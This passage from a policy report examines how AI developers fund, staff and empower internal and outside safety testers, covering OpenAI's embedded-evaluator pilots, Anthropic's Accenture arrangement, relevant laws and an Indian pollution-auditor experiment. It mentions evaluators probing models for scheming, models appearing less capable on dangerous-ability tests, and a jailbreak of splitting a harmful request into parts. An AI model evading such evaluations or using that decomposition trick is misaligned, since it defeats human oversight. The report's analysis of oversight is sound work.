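Under its contract, Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. Apollo's first argument for embedding was that some of the worst risks arise during internal use, so the public will learn least about the models to which that argument most applies. However, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full, unredacted report, and Transluce can take a dispute directly to that committee. Because the committee can veto safety decisions, Transluce has direct access to people who can stop a launch. Anthropic's policy doesn't give any of its own testers that access.

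### Who pays

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) gives the combined figure. Spread evenly, Anthropic's share is $200 million a year, roughly 180 times the salaries of the three-person audit team in the earlier example. The money is for building capacity in a new field, so most of it may not go toward checking Anthropic's models.

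The easiest system to set up is one where the developer pays the evaluator, because the developer wants the work done and has the money. Most companies pay their financial auditors this way. But a client who dislikes one auditor's opinions can hire another, so an evaluator that wants its contract renewed has a reason to soften its findings.

Accenture has further reasons to be lenient with Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies formed a joint business group to sell Claude to large firms, and Anthropic (2025) said about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on it. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Faculty found that Claude was unsafe to deploy, Accenture, its parent company, would have to explain this to the customers for whom it was deploying Claude.

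Accenture can answer that it is too big to need Anthropic's money. Its yearly revenue is around $70 billion, so it could lose the evaluation contract without much harm, whereas a small non-profit that depended on such a contract might not survive. This answers the concern about the fee, but not the one about the wider business. Anthropic's own criteria are that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might meet these criteria and still have more to lose from a bad report than METR does.

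Some evaluators refuse payment from the companies they evaluate. Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement. Refusing a fee removes it as a source of influence, but someone else has to pay the staff. If six evaluators each earned $380,000 a year, the top of the pay range for OpenAI's technology audit leader, four months of their time would cost $760,000. Donors can afford a few pilots at that price, but would find it much harder to fund a year-round team inside every large developer. Donors also have their own opinions about which risks deserve attention.

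Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation". Stanciuc reports that it will pay Accenture directly for now, but would prefer money from a pooled fund or from government, neither of which is available yet.

In a pooled system, developers would pay into a common fund under a fixed rule, for example in proportion to revenue. A separate body would choose the evaluators and assign them to companies. A developer that disliked a report could not cut the evaluator's fee, because its contribution would stay the same. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat used such a central pool. The difficulty is deciding who governs the fund, because developers with the power to appoint its directors may all prefer undemanding evaluators. A voluntary fund could also lose its largest contributor in the year that company received the worst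 report.

Governments could fund outside evaluators from taxes or a compulsory fee, which a developer couldn't withdraw. They could also require companies to give evaluators access. But public agencies struggle to match AI industry salaries, and a government in dispute with a developer might be tempted to use its evaluators as leverage. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. This objection applies to government staff doing the evaluations, but much less to a government paying METR or Apollo to do them.

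### Less than Altman promised

The most common criticism of OpenAI's pilots is that they don't provide the access Altman pledged. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read Slack would have trouble doing her job. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, so the criticism seems correct for its pilot.

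Mowshowitz calls the four organisations good picks and is glad that the pilots are happening, since nobody forced OpenAI to do anything. But he thinks OpenAI is backing away from the pledge, because its announcement cited the White House accord and left out Altman's promise. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, had the same worry in October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they asked the company's safety committees not to let their dismissal become a pretext for giving outside auditors less access.

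OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Some caution is reasonable when a company first gives outsiders access to its most valuable secrets. A six-week trial that leads to something larger in 2027, as Transluce and OpenAI intend, would be a sensible way to begin, but a trial is not what Altman promised.

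In early December, Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called Meinke's statement a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give, and was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions during the talks.

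Nightingale sided with Apollo. In a memo that Faisal quotes, the group judged the access insufficient to assess the claims Apollo had agreed to examine. It is too early to know who is right, and the talks may still produce a wider scope. But four claims about training, testing, internal use and detectable reasoning seem impossible to assess from one part of one model's training, so if Meinke's description is accurate, Apollo will have to leave most of them unresolved.

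The episode also shows that an outside evaluator can make a complaint public more freely than an employee can. Within three weeks of the announcement, the public knew that Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about access. An OpenAI employee who posted the same complaint would have seriously risked her job. But Apollo can do little to put pressure on OpenAI except publicize the dispute or leave. OpenAI can wait, and if Apollo leaves, OpenAI can invite a less demanding evaluator.

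### Evaluators' own ties

Critics also doubt that the evaluators are outsiders. AI safety is a small field, and people move between the organisations that test models and the companies that build them. Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined the company. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, once worked at OpenAI. An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer may not want to embarrass it, and one who used to work there may be judging friends. Goodfire's position was even more delicate because OpenAI had reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire turned down.

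Cooling-off periods deal with some of this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes them in its protocols, along with disclosure of conflicts. A long enough gap between evaluating a company and working for it would remove the most direct temptation, but it would also discourage some good candidates from becoming evaluators. Few people can judge a frontier training run and have never worked, or wanted to work, for a company that does one.

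Sceptics also complain that evaluators belong to the same social circle as the people they check. Many safety researchers at both developers and evaluators have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and whose donors have paid for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. A shared fear of catastrophe might well make evaluators too ready to see danger, but it could still make them lenient towards a company they consider more responsible than others. That fear also affects what they look for. Scheming is prominent in the OpenAI pilots, while a consumer group or a trade union might have begun with fraud or discrimination.

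A narrow circle of evaluators needs people from outside it. Accenture looks better by that standard than it did on funding, because it comes from corporate consulting and has a different idea of what can go wrong. A developer that wanted a range of biases could invite a consulting firm and a safety non-profit to examine the same question separately, then publish both answers.

### Replacing the people inside

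If outside evaluators work at a company for free, its managers may question why it employs so many of its own. In the earlier example, putting a tester in each of six teams took nine salaries. A finance director looking for savings could point out that METR sends six people and charges nothing. The public might not object, because outside evaluators look more independent than the staff they would replace.

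No developer has proposed replacing its internal team with outside evaluators. Anthropic accepts that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers, holds that outside assessments complement internal safety processes "but do not replace" them. Both statements are easy to make while budgets are growing. A company could prevent outside evaluators from gradually replacing its internal team by fixing the team's size in advance, or at least by requiring the board to approve any cut.

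Replacing internal teams with outside evaluators would also make the evaluators less effective. Transluce will leave after six weeks, and someone at OpenAI will have to fix the problems it finds. Outside evaluators also need employees who know which records exist and can explain them. When METR took part in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, its technical contact at OpenAI was Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers the company dismissed in October.

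## How budgets and mandates are justified

Inside a company, the head of testing usually has to argue for the team's budget, in competition with product teams that can point to last quarter's sales. The head of testing has less to show, because good testing prevents problems that nobody then sees. The choice of argument also affects what the team does, since a team meant to impress customers will do different work from one meant to satisfy a regulator.

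### What the teams use up

Testers need people, computing power, access to models and time before a release. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, sets out these needs for teams that evaluate the most capable models.

Suitable evaluators might have a PhD in a relevant subject, have designed a widely used test, or have worked in the field for three years. They are expensive because the development team wants to hire many of the same people. Evaluators also need enough computing power to run long tests, run several at once and repeat them. Chips running an attack on a model can't be used at the same time to train the next model or serve customers.

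Evaluators may need access to the model's written reasoning, its raw outputs and a version with as few safeguards as possible. Access costs less money, but engineers have to prepare the version with reduced safeguards, and each extra person who can use it adds to the risk of a leak.

The code also calls for engineering support, partly to fix software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. This support would be tempting to cut, because without it a company's model would score lower on tests of dangerous abilities and so seem safer.

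The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and assessment methods. METR had ten business days to assess Claude Mythos 5.1.

Suppose a company spends $50 million a year on testing and audit. Salaries for 60 people at $380,000 each come to $22.8 million, and benefits add $5.7 million. Computing takes another $15 million, and outside specialists and laboratory work take the remaining $6.5 million. The budget leaves out calendar time because the team isn't billed for it, but that time may cost the company more than everything else combined.

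### Expected loss and the price of delay

The simplest argument for the team is that it prevents losses larger than its cost. To take an invented example, suppose the team costs $50 million a year and the company has a 3 per cent chance each year of an accident that would cost it $5 billion in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. If the team reduces that chance to 2 per cent, it saves the company an average of $50 million a year, which equals its cost.

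A loss of $5 billion is plausible. Equifax agreed in 2019 to pay up to $700 million to settle claims over its data breach, and common estimates put the direct cost to Boeing of the 737 MAX crashes at around $20 billion. People have also begun to sue AI developers. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reports a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and notes that Anthropic's prospectus warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

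Testing costs more if it delays a release. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Fortune, or about $1.3 billion a week. If a new model would add 5 per cent to that, which is another guess, each week of delay would cost about $65 million in revenue, more than the team costs in a year.

The yearly balance is:

balance = (p × L) − C − (w × g)

Here *p* is the reduction in the yearly chance of an accident, *L* is the loss an accident would cause, *C* is the cost of the team, *w* is the weeks of delay per year, and *g* is the revenue forgone per week of delay. The table varies one or two guesses at a time, with amounts in millions of dollars.

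| Guess | Loss avoided | Team | Delay | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| One week's delay | 50 | 50 | 65 | −65 |
| One week, but half the forgone revenue would have gone on costs | 50 | 50 | 33 | −33 |
| One week, and the new model adds 20 per cent | 50 | 50 | 262 | −262 |
| Three weeks' delay | 50 | 50 | 196 | −196 |
| One week, and the team cuts the chance by two points | 100 | 50 | 65 | −15 |
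| One week, and the accident would cost $20 billion | 200 | 50 | 65 | +85 |

With a week's delay, the team has to cut the chance of an accident by 2.3 percentage points to break even. With three weeks' delay, the required cut rises to 4.9 points, which is impossible if the chance was only 3 per cent to begin with.

The head of testing has several good replies. Revenue isn't profit, since serving customers takes computing power. Some customers will buy a week later. Most testing can also happen while developers are still working on the model, so it delays the release only if testers find something serious. If that holds up a release for one week every five years, the average cost is only $13 million a year. And when testers find a real fault, much of the delay is due to the fault itself, which the company might otherwise have had to fix after customers discovered it.

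The head of product can reply that a customer who switches to a competitor during the delay may never come back. He can also point to the 20 business days in the EU code. If developers handed over a finished model and waited four weeks for the results, the company would forgo about $260 million, more than five times the team's budget. This is a strong financial argument for testing early versions, which supporters of embedded testers want for other reasons.

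In practice, the calculation favours the head of product, because he can support his 5 per cent with sales data from earlier releases. The head of testing has no similar evidence for her one percentage point, because nobody has a record of AI accidents with and without a red team. Directors will probably undervalue testing if they treat both numbers as equally reliable, and will give it no value at all if they ignore hers because it is uncertain. An insurer's premium would be a more neutral estimate of the risk, but the Financial Times reported in 2025 that insurers were reluctant to offer OpenAI and Anthropic full cover.

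The company's losses are also smaller than society's. Suppose an accident did $5 trillion of damage and the company was worth $500 billion. Its shareholders could lose at most a tenth of the total, so a company that counted only its own losses would spend too little on prevention. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, in which the threat of a lawsuit is a weaker deterrent because the company couldn't pay the full damages.

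However, if the calculation counts society's full loss, the head of testing can justify almost any budget by imagining a large enough disaster. If a team reduces the yearly chance of a $5 trillion disaster by one hundredth of a percentage point, the expected saving is $500 million a year, enough to pay for ten such teams. Nobody could tell a reduction that small from no reduction at all, and a sceptical finance director would be right to point this out. Expected loss is therefore a good reason to have a team, but it doesn't help much in deciding how big the team should be.

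The cost of delay also helps explain why companies are more willing to hire testers than to give them authority. A tester who can hold a release for a week can cost the company more with one decision than her whole team costs in a year, so a finance director might approve 60 salaries but resist a mandate that includes this power. Headcount is therefore a misleading measure of how seriously a company takes testing. The number of days the team gets with each model, and who can shorten that time, would be more informative.

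### Customers, reputation and influence

A second commercial argument is that testing helps the company sell. A bank will want evidence that a model is secure before giving it access to customers' records. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ways the company checks its controls, including outside security certificates, red teaming, and penetration tests, in which specialists try to break into a system. A large customer's lawyers can ask for this kind of evidence.

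At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. If customers' trust in its testing protected just one thousandth of that, the protected revenue would exceed the team's $50 million cost. But it is hard to know whether customers pay for testing. Many choose a model mainly on price and ability, and those who want a certificate may not care how thorough the testing behind it was.

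Testing can also bring a company political influence. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team works for officials as well as colleagues, and Fortune's 2025 profile of the team described how its public work supports Anthropic's reputation for safety and its influence in government. A company that can show legislators what a model can do will get more attention than one that only has an opinion. This gives the team a source of support inside the company even when its findings don't improve a product.

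This support is biased towards some kinds of finding. A demonstration of a model breaking into a computer network is dramatic and supports the company's message that AI in general is becoming dangerous, while a discovery that staff delete conversation records too soon is dull and reflects badly on this company in particular. A manager who had to justify the budget by its public effect would have a reason to spend it on demonstrations, which would leave her team less time for the dull work even if she hid nothing.

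Political value can also disappear after an election or become a liability. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suited it. If an administration dislikes warnings about AI, a team that produces them may reduce the company's influence. The Frontier Red Team's public role is a good reason to fund some of its work, but a company should not rely on the same argument to fund its basic release tests.

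### A fixed share of research spending

Some researchers want to set a minimum share of spending for safety so that it isn't argued over every year. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, had asked leading developers for the same minimum in 2023. That year OpenAI promised a smaller share for safety, 20 per cent of its computing power.

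The advantage of a share over a fixed sum is that it grows with the company. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models increases four- or fivefold each year. If a safety team had 5 per cent of a company's computing power and kept the same machines while everything else grew at that rate, it would have only about 1 per cent a year later, even though nobody had cut its budget. A share also makes it easier for competitors to agree, because each can promise the same fraction without revealing what it spends.

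The main problem is deciding what counts as safety. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it safer and also easier to sell. If the company counts this work, it may reach its target just by relabeling what it already does. If it excludes all work with commercial value, it may leave out some of its most useful safety research. When the target is a share of computing power, it can also be unclear whether the company means the machines it has now or those it will have next year.

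Testers and auditors might get little even if a company really spent a third of its research budget on safety. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research, including $3.3 billion on safety. It could put almost all of the safety money into new training methods, leaving the $50 million team with only 1.5 per cent. New training methods may well be the better use of the money, but the board can't learn from them whether last month's release was safe. To protect its testing and audit budgets, a company would have to set a separate minimum for them.

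Outsiders would also struggle to verify safety's share of a company's budget from its securities filings. US accounting rules require a company to disclose its total spending on research and development, but not to list safety separately. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each report a single total.

Companies sometimes publish safety figures voluntarily. In September 2021, Facebook said it had spent more than $13 billion on safety and security since 2016 and had 40,000 people working on them. The spending figure covered everything from removing posts to protecting accounts, and readers couldn't tell from it whether Facebook had spent enough. Anthropic's promise of at least $1 billion over five years under its agreement with Accenture is also hard to interpret, and it concerns outside evaluators. A more useful disclosure would include how many people test models before release, how much computing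 power they use and how many days they have with each model.

### Budgets that line managers cannot cut

The best-known case for a protected budget comes from spaceflight. The space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts, after foam insulation had damaged its wing during launch. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam. Safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their resources and couldn't carry out detailed analyses of their own. The programme was also under pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station by February 2004.

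The board recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers who would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. They would also analyse hazards and independently verify that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund the group directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". The board also recommended that the headquarters safety office control the programme's safety staff and have its own resources.

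These recommendations combined the budget with the mandate by giving engineers both independent funding and a say over exceptions. Without that say, managers could have heard their objections and launched anyway. Without the funding, managers could have left them too few people to examine the evidence. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a board-funded group that decided whether a model could be released without a test required by the company's safety framework. The group would differ from internal audit, since the IIA keeps auditors out of such decisions.

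The Columbia board's recommendation is expert judgement after one disaster, so it doesn't prove that protected budgets prevent accidents. The board looked for examples in well-regarded organisations, including the US Navy's submarine and nuclear reactor programmes, but those organisations differ from NASA in many ways besides funding. AI companies differ from all of these because they release a model every few months and have to watch their competitors. The recommendation most convincingly supports the narrower claim that a programme manager who pays for safety analysis out of the same budget as everything else can weaken it without deciding to.

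The IIA's standards also protect auditors by making shortages visible to the board. The chief auditor has to work out whether her team has enough people, money and technology to carry out its plan. If it doesn't, she has to tell the board how the shortage affects the work and what she intends to do about it. The board should discuss the team's resources with her at least once a year.

Suppose her plan needs 400 days of work and the chief executive persuades the board to fund only 300. She would have to explain which audits she will drop, such as those on incident response and some of those on release decisions. The directors can still save the money, but they have to accept that those audits won't happen. A list of dropped audits is usually a better basis for the decision than an estimate of how much 100 days of auditing would reduce the chance of a catastrophe.

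No comparable professional rule covers the head of a red team. A company could write a similar requirement into her mandate, obliging her to report every test she left out for lack of people, computing power or time. This would cost almost nothing and would help directors judge whether the team found few failures because there were few to find or because it tested only briefly.

Protecting a red team's money may not be enough when computing power is scarce. A team with $15 million can't always spend it on computing, because security rules may prevent it from testing an unreleased model on anyone else's machines. The company's machines may be busy with a training run that the chief executive cares about. The budget therefore needs to include a quota of machines that the development team can't borrow without the board's permission, and some will stand idle between releases. Product managers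 will see this as waste, so the board has to explain in advance why it accepts the idle time.

### Public goals

Anthropic uses public goals to help secure resources for safety work. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists projects with target dates, and the company says publishing them creates a "forcing function". Many of the projects need people from different departments to work together. A manager who wants another department's engineers can point out that the company has promised the result by a certain date. The full version of the roadmap goes to all full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

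The goal of matching the bug bounty participants, which the company declared met in October, was specific enough that staff knew what they had to build. Publishing the goal may have helped them get the people and machines they needed, though the company might have done the same work without publishing it.

However, a goal for results doesn't protect a budget. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of its "moonshot" security research from 15 May to 30 September. This research explores unconventional ways to stop the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic chose to put the resources into a broad programme of more ordinary security improvements, which it expected to do more good. It also said early discussions had made it doubt whether isolated networks, one of the ideas under study, were feasible within the next year or two.

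A company that couldn't change its plans would waste money, but the freedom to change them would also let it postpone a goal because a product team wanted the engineers. Anthropic promises to try to avoid weakening goals merely because it can't carry them out, and it publishes and explains its changes. That makes a change more embarrassing than it would be in a private plan. This pressure is strongest when outsiders can understand the goal, and they would find it hard to check "a strong majority" of a partly secret list of security improvements.

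Public goals can also draw resources away from work that has no goal. Anthropic does not have to report publicly if a routine test gets fewer hours because its staff are finishing a roadmap item. In the same month, the company decided not to set a new goal for data retention, saying that other internal processes would provide enough pressure. They may, but outsiders have no deadline against which to check progress.

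### What laws and official commitments require

A legal duty means the finance director can no longer treat a red team or audit function as optional in the yearly budget. The duties in force or pending in late 2026 vary widely in how directly they concern internal teams.

| Measure | What it means for internal functions | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice, Commitment 8 | Named people to oversee, manage, monitor and give assurance on severe risks, with appropriate resources | Voluntary, but one way to comply with a binding law |
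| California's SB 53 | A published framework that covers internal governance; an anonymous reporting channel | Penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework; incident reports within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits, from 2028, which staff will have to support | State law |
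| White House joint commitment | An internal team to check controls; an independent board committee | No announced enforcement |

The EU code goes furthest on resources. Its Commitment 8 requires a company's governing bodies to make sure the people responsible for managing severe risks get appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. The European Commission presumes that a company has met the rules on responsibility if it follows a standard arrangement that includes a board committee to oversee risk and a chief auditor, or someone similar, with an internal audit function or its equivalent.

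Under that arrangement, the executive who monitors risk can't also run research or product development. A company whose safety officer was its chief scientist, as Anthropic's reportedly was in 2024, would have to give the monitoring job to another executive to benefit from the presumption. The code's examples of a healthy risk culture include pay and independence that encourage staff to assess risks without bias, and anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns.

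The weakness is the word "appropriate", which the code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing severe risks. A finance director can't tell from that definition whether to pay for 20 people or 200. The closest the code comes to a number is 20 business days for evaluations, and it gives that only as an example. Still, if the head of testing has staff but too little computing power, she can show in a budget meeting that computing power is on the list of things the company has agreed to provide.

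Companies don't have to sign the code. Meta declined in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer can show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding, and the overview said the Commission could begin enforcing its rules for these models from 2 August 2026.

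The Act allows fines on these developers of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $68 billion, the maximum would be about $2 billion. A one-in-forty chance each year of paying that fine would have an expected cost of about $51 million a year, enough to justify the hypothetical team. The real chance of a maximum fine over an underfunded test team is probably much lower, but a finance director can't dismiss that risk as easily as a company's voluntary commitment.

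A company's published framework may reveal little about whether it has provided resources for oversight. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), is the company's public account of how it meets the EU code and California's law. Its section on responsibility makes the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary responsible for oversight in the EU and mentions legal and compliance reviews, but not budgets or internal audit. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once a year and to write a plan to correct any failure to follow the EU code. Material changes go to the Irish board and to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. The document only summarizes what the code requires, so OpenAI may have settled the budgets privately.

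California's SB 53 gives companies more discretion. A large developer must write, carry out and publish a safety framework, as CalMatters explains, and the law firm ZwillGen notes that the framework must cover internal governance controls. The company chooses those controls, but it can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't follow its own framework, according to an analysis from the California Legislature. If the framework promises that a separate team will test each model, that team therefore has some legal protection.

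The more precisely a company describes its testing, the easier it is to show that it broke its word, so companies have an incentive to be vague. A cautious lawyer would replace "60 testers will have 20 days" with "suitable experts will have adequate time". OpenAI's framework says that the company "may" seek input from outside experts, which commits it to very little. Regulators could reduce the problem by asking every company for the same few facts, so that honest companies would no longer be at a disadvantage for being precise.

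The penalty is also small compared with the revenue lost by delaying a new model. At $65 million a week, the extra revenue from the model would cover a $1 million penalty in under three hours. The bill originally set a maximum of $10 million, according to the California State Assembly, but even that would have equaled only about a day of the extra revenue. A company that follows SB 53 is probably more worried about lawsuits, publicity and its relations with the state than about the penalty.

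SB 53 does more for people inside the company. Developers must offer an anonymous channel for reporting serious dangers, give monthly updates on the status of a report, and brief officers and directors every quarter, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. They may not retaliate against employees who report such dangers to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Somebody has to run this system, so the law creates at least one internal job that a company can't abolish. However, lawmakers removed contractors from the protections, which is a serious gap for red teaming because it often depends on them.

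New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for large developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. Their duties include publishing safety frameworks and reporting critical incidents within 72 hours, according to a November 2026 guide from the news site The Paypers. A company can't investigate an incident in three days unless it has people on call and good records. The deadline gives a security team or an auditor a practical reason to ask for both, though it doesn't set a budget for either.

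Illinois's SB 315 may have a larger effect. According to a July 2026 summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Preparing for these audits takes work. An outside auditor may find and report, for example, that a company has no record of which version of a model its staff tested. Many companies in other industries use internal auditors to find such problems first, so the law could lead AI developers to build the same function. A company could also do the minimum and use its internal staff mainly to prepare paperwork for the audit.

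The White House accord, formally the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, contains the most direct promise about internal teams. Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The text in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) commits every company that trains and deploys frontier models to four layers of control:

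1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after deployment.
2. The company must "empower an internal team" to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors.

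This is close to the three lines model with an outside check added. xAI, which reportedly had no safety department, would have to create a new function for the second layer. Anthropic would have to identify which of its teams checks the controls and give that team a route to independent directors. But the two-page document doesn't define "empower", so a company could satisfy it by giving the team a protected budget and the right to see everything, or by only giving two existing employees a new title.

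Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that the companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and that the signatories accept it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If the standards specified what an empowered team needs, including its reporting line and budget, the promise would be much easier to check.

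The accord could also gain legal force indirectly. If a developer copied the promise of an internal team into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California's attorney general could seek a penalty if the company broke it. A promise made only in a separate voluntary policy would probably not carry the same penalty. US consumer protection law might still apply if the company advertised a team that didn't exist, but a case over an underfunded team would be much harder to bring.

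## Whether separation makes testers find and report more

When a company separates its testers from its developers, the testers lose some of their knowledge of the model. The separation is worthwhile only if they then find more faults or report more of the faults they find. Supporters of a board-level function and of outside evaluators mainly expect more honest reporting, while supporters of embedded testers expect separated testers to find fewer faults.

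No published experiment has changed who an AI tester reports to while keeping the tester's skill and access the same. The best experiment on independence took place in Indian factories and mostly concerned honest reporting.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Most of these factories used a private auditing firm, which they chose, paid and could later replace. The regulator, the auditors and the factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably inventing readings instead of taking samples.

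Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement at about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
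3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat readings earned more.

To calculate the bonus, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the normal spread of readings for that pollutant. They then averaged the scores for water and air. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average fee at 45,000.

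Under the old system, auditors at ordinary plants reported only 7 per cent of dust readings from boiler chimneys as above the legal limit, while the engineers who repeated the measurements found 59 per cent above it. Auditors often reported figures between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit, which made a plant look legal but not suspiciously clean.

| Share of dust readings just under the limit | Ordinary plants | Reformed plants |
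|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors at ordinary plants falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that share to about 5 per cent. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the most risk from the regulator.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal under the new rules than under the old ones. The reform therefore can't have succeeded merely by attracting more skilled or more honest firms. Few other studies of auditors hold skill constant.

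Every plant in the reform group got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and repeat checks together, so the experiment supports the whole package but can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of the parts would work alone. For example, if a central fund pays auditors but the factory still chooses them, they still have a reason to build a reputation for leniency.

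The bonus is a partial exception because it started a year late. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation just as it began, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately, so something else that changed at those plants that winter could have contributed. They also found tentative evidence that the repeat checks helped. Late in the second year, they began checking some ordinary plants without warning, and auditors whose work had just been checked there became more accurate.

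The Gujarat auditors worked for separate firms both before and after the reform, but that did not make them honest while the factories chose and paid them. This is a reason not to trust an AI evaluator merely because it is a separate organisation, and it supports the pooled funding that Anthropic says it would prefer. The experiment did not test whether an employee who answered to a factory's board would have done better or worse, because none of its auditors was a factory employee.

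An AI company could copy the repeat checks without moving anyone to another department. If a second team reran a random fifth of a red team's tests, a tester who misreported ten results would have about an 11 per cent chance of escaping every check (0.8 to the tenth power). The second team would need to use the same version of the model and run each test enough times to account for variation in its answers.

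Repeat checks are much less useful for finding new kinds of failure. The Gujarat auditors had to measure pollutants specified by law, while a red team is supposed to look for failures that nobody has listed. If neither the first team nor the team checking its work thinks of splitting a request for a toxic agent's recipe into five questions, their results will agree even though both missed that way of getting the recipe. The experiment is therefore better evidence about fixed evaluations than about red teaming.

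### How an employer affects judgement

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their figures were false. An AI tester is more likely to face a question without a clear answer, such as whether a chemist would find a recipe useful. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, a process they call moral seduction. If they are right, hiring honest testers and telling them to be objective won't be enough.

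Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested part of this idea in three experiments. In the first, 139 professional auditors at a large accounting firm read five cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company in the case had hired them, and the other half imagined that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for the others.

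The difference is modest but statistically significant. When the auditors made their own valuations, those working for the company were again more generous, but that difference could have been due to chance. The cases were hypothetical, and the auditors had reasons to be careful. The consent form mentioned bias in its title, and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice. The effect might be larger with a real client to please, but this experiment can't show that.

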